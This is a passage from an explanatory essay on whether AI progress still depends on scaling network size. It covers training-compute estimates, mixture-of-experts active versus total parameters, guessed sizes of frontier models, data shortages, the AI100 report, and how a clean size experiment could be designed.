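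"Most" still allows exceptions. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov, who writes about the economics of AI hardware, points out Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10²⁶. He considers 3 × 10²⁶ plausible for Fable 5. Even a run of that size would cover less than half the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5 by the same calculation, but it would mean that Anthropic's best released models still depended on unusually large runs.

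The disclosure also doesn't make compute unimportant. Anthropic's spending on compute has grown fourfold a year, to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Developers need compute to serve customers and to test ideas as well as to train finished models. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

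(research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

Under this formula, quadrupling the compute for experiments makes progress about 1.9 times as fast, even if no network gets larger. Spending on compute can therefore bring large gains when making networks larger helps little.

### What counts as size?

In an ordinary, or dense, network, every parameter takes part in processing every token. A mixture-of-experts network contains many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and a component called a router picks a few of them for each token. Such a network has two sizes. Its total parameters determine how much memory it needs, and its active parameters, the ones it uses for a given token, determine the computation:

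C ≈ 6 × (active parameters) × (training tokens).

Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, but only about one in 30 is active for any given token. It has about 14 times as many parameters as Chinchilla but does about half as much computation per token. Gundlach's team used an estimate from earlier research that this design, called mixture of experts, is equivalent to about doubling the compute. The inactive parameters evidently help, but a scaling law fitted to dense networks has no separate term for them, whether N counts all the parameters or only the active ones.

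OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the sizes of their leading models, so outsiders infer them from prices and from the memory of the chips that run them. A rack of Nvidia's GB200 chips has 14 terabytes of fast memory. A network of 7 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would fill half of that and leave the rest for users' conversations. The last three rows below are guesses of this kind. Nesov made the one for Opus, and a commenter on *My picture of the present in AI* made the other two.

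| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 175 billion |
| PaLM (2022) | 540 billion | 540 billion |
| Llama 3.1 (2024) | 405 billion | 405 billion |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1 trillion | about 33 billion |
| Claude Opus 4 series | perhaps 3.6 trillion | perhaps 450 billion |
| OpenAI's "Spud" | perhaps 6 to 7 trillion | perhaps 800 billion |
| Claude Mythos | perhaps 10 trillion | perhaps 800 billion |

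If the guesses are right, the largest networks have grown more than 50-fold in total parameters since GPT-3 but less than fivefold in active parameters. The guesses may well be wrong. Nesov estimated that Opus had 650 billion active parameters, then lowered the figure because of a disclosure from Anthropic.

Small models have caught up with much larger, older ones. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scores about the same as the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. Meta trained the smaller model on about 15 trillion tokens and the larger one on about 2 trillion, so the two runs took similar amounts of compute, roughly 7 × 10²³ and 8 × 10²³ operations. The additional training text made up for the smaller number of parameters. Reasoning training can also make up for having fewer parameters. On the scale that Ho and colleagues fitted, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini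 scores 2.16 and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09.

Such comparisons show that there are ways to reach a given score besides making a network larger, but they don't show what a larger network would gain from the newer methods. Some small models also get part of their ability from large ones through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs. Nesov suspects that a late version of Opus 4 learned from Mythos in this way. If so, Mythos contributed to progress even for people who never used it.

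### Is scaling running out?

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) is a Stanford project whose expert panel reports every five years. In its November 2026 report, the panel credits scaling with the main advances in generative AI since 2021 but finds that scaling is running into limits on data and compute, as Smith (2026) summarizes in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*. According to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, the panel thinks that developers will turn to better algorithms, longer reasoning and smaller networks, and that "AI is not yet paying its way".

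Making a network larger can bring poor returns if there is too little text to train it on. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* estimates that a network with about 3 trillion active parameters would make the best use of a one-gigawatt data center. At 20 tokens per parameter, that network needs 60 trillion tokens. According to the published Chinchilla formula, making it ten times larger and training it on ten times as much text would lower its loss by 0.040 nats. If no more text were available, the same increase in size would lower the loss by 0.013 nats, about a third as much.

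Developers have some ways around the shortage. Muennighoff and colleagues found that repeating a text up to about four times is nearly as good as having new text. Models can also write synthetic text for other models to learn from, and Patel and Han regard its value as a crucial open question. If it adds little, they expect the main source of pretraining progress to stall, because nobody is producing another internet's worth of text, but they see no particular reason to think this is the case. They also cite AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that automated researchers could speed up work on data, since a short training run is enough to test many choices of text. OpenAI's loss fell faster than ever in 2026, so any shortage of text has yet to show in its results.

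The panel has stronger evidence about where progress has moved, since Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the capabilities index began rising faster at about the time reasoning models arrived. However, better algorithms may not replace scale. Gundlach and colleagues warn that if the most valuable algorithms need large amounts of compute, limits on compute will slow algorithmic progress too. Researchers who can run only small experiments might even discard a method that would have worked well in a larger network.

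Developers are also still building larger networks. Anthropic has postponed a training run to January 2027, and Nesov expects that run to use perhaps 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations and produce a model bigger than Fable. Anthropic presumably expects the extra size to be worth paying for, which is some evidence about returns, though the company could be mistaken.

### What a clean test would need

To isolate the effect of size, a developer would have to train several networks with the same recipe and source of text, tuning settings such as the learning rate separately for each. The developer would also have to decide in advance whether the amount of text stays fixed or grows with the network, because the two designs measure different effects. Mixture-of-experts networks should all have the same ratio of active to total parameters. Every network would then get the same post-training, without distillation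 from the larger ones, and the same limit on thinking tokens. The tests should be hard enough that the largest network still fails often and easy enough that the smallest sometimes succeeds.

Existing comparisons meet only some of these conditions. Meta's Llama 3.1 family has only three sizes, and the uncertainty in their scores is large. The running-sum experiment on long tasks used at most four sizes per family and tested a single artificial skill. Patel and Han's grid of recipes and texts comes closest in design. Adding network size as a third dimension would also show which recipes help large networks most.

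A company already training a frontier model could train two smaller versions, at a tenth and a hundredth of the size, with about 1% more pretraining compute. This is because a network a tenth of the size takes a hundredth of the compute when parameters and training text grow in proportion. Testing an older recipe at the same scales would take far more compute, because someone would have to train an out-of-date network at full size.
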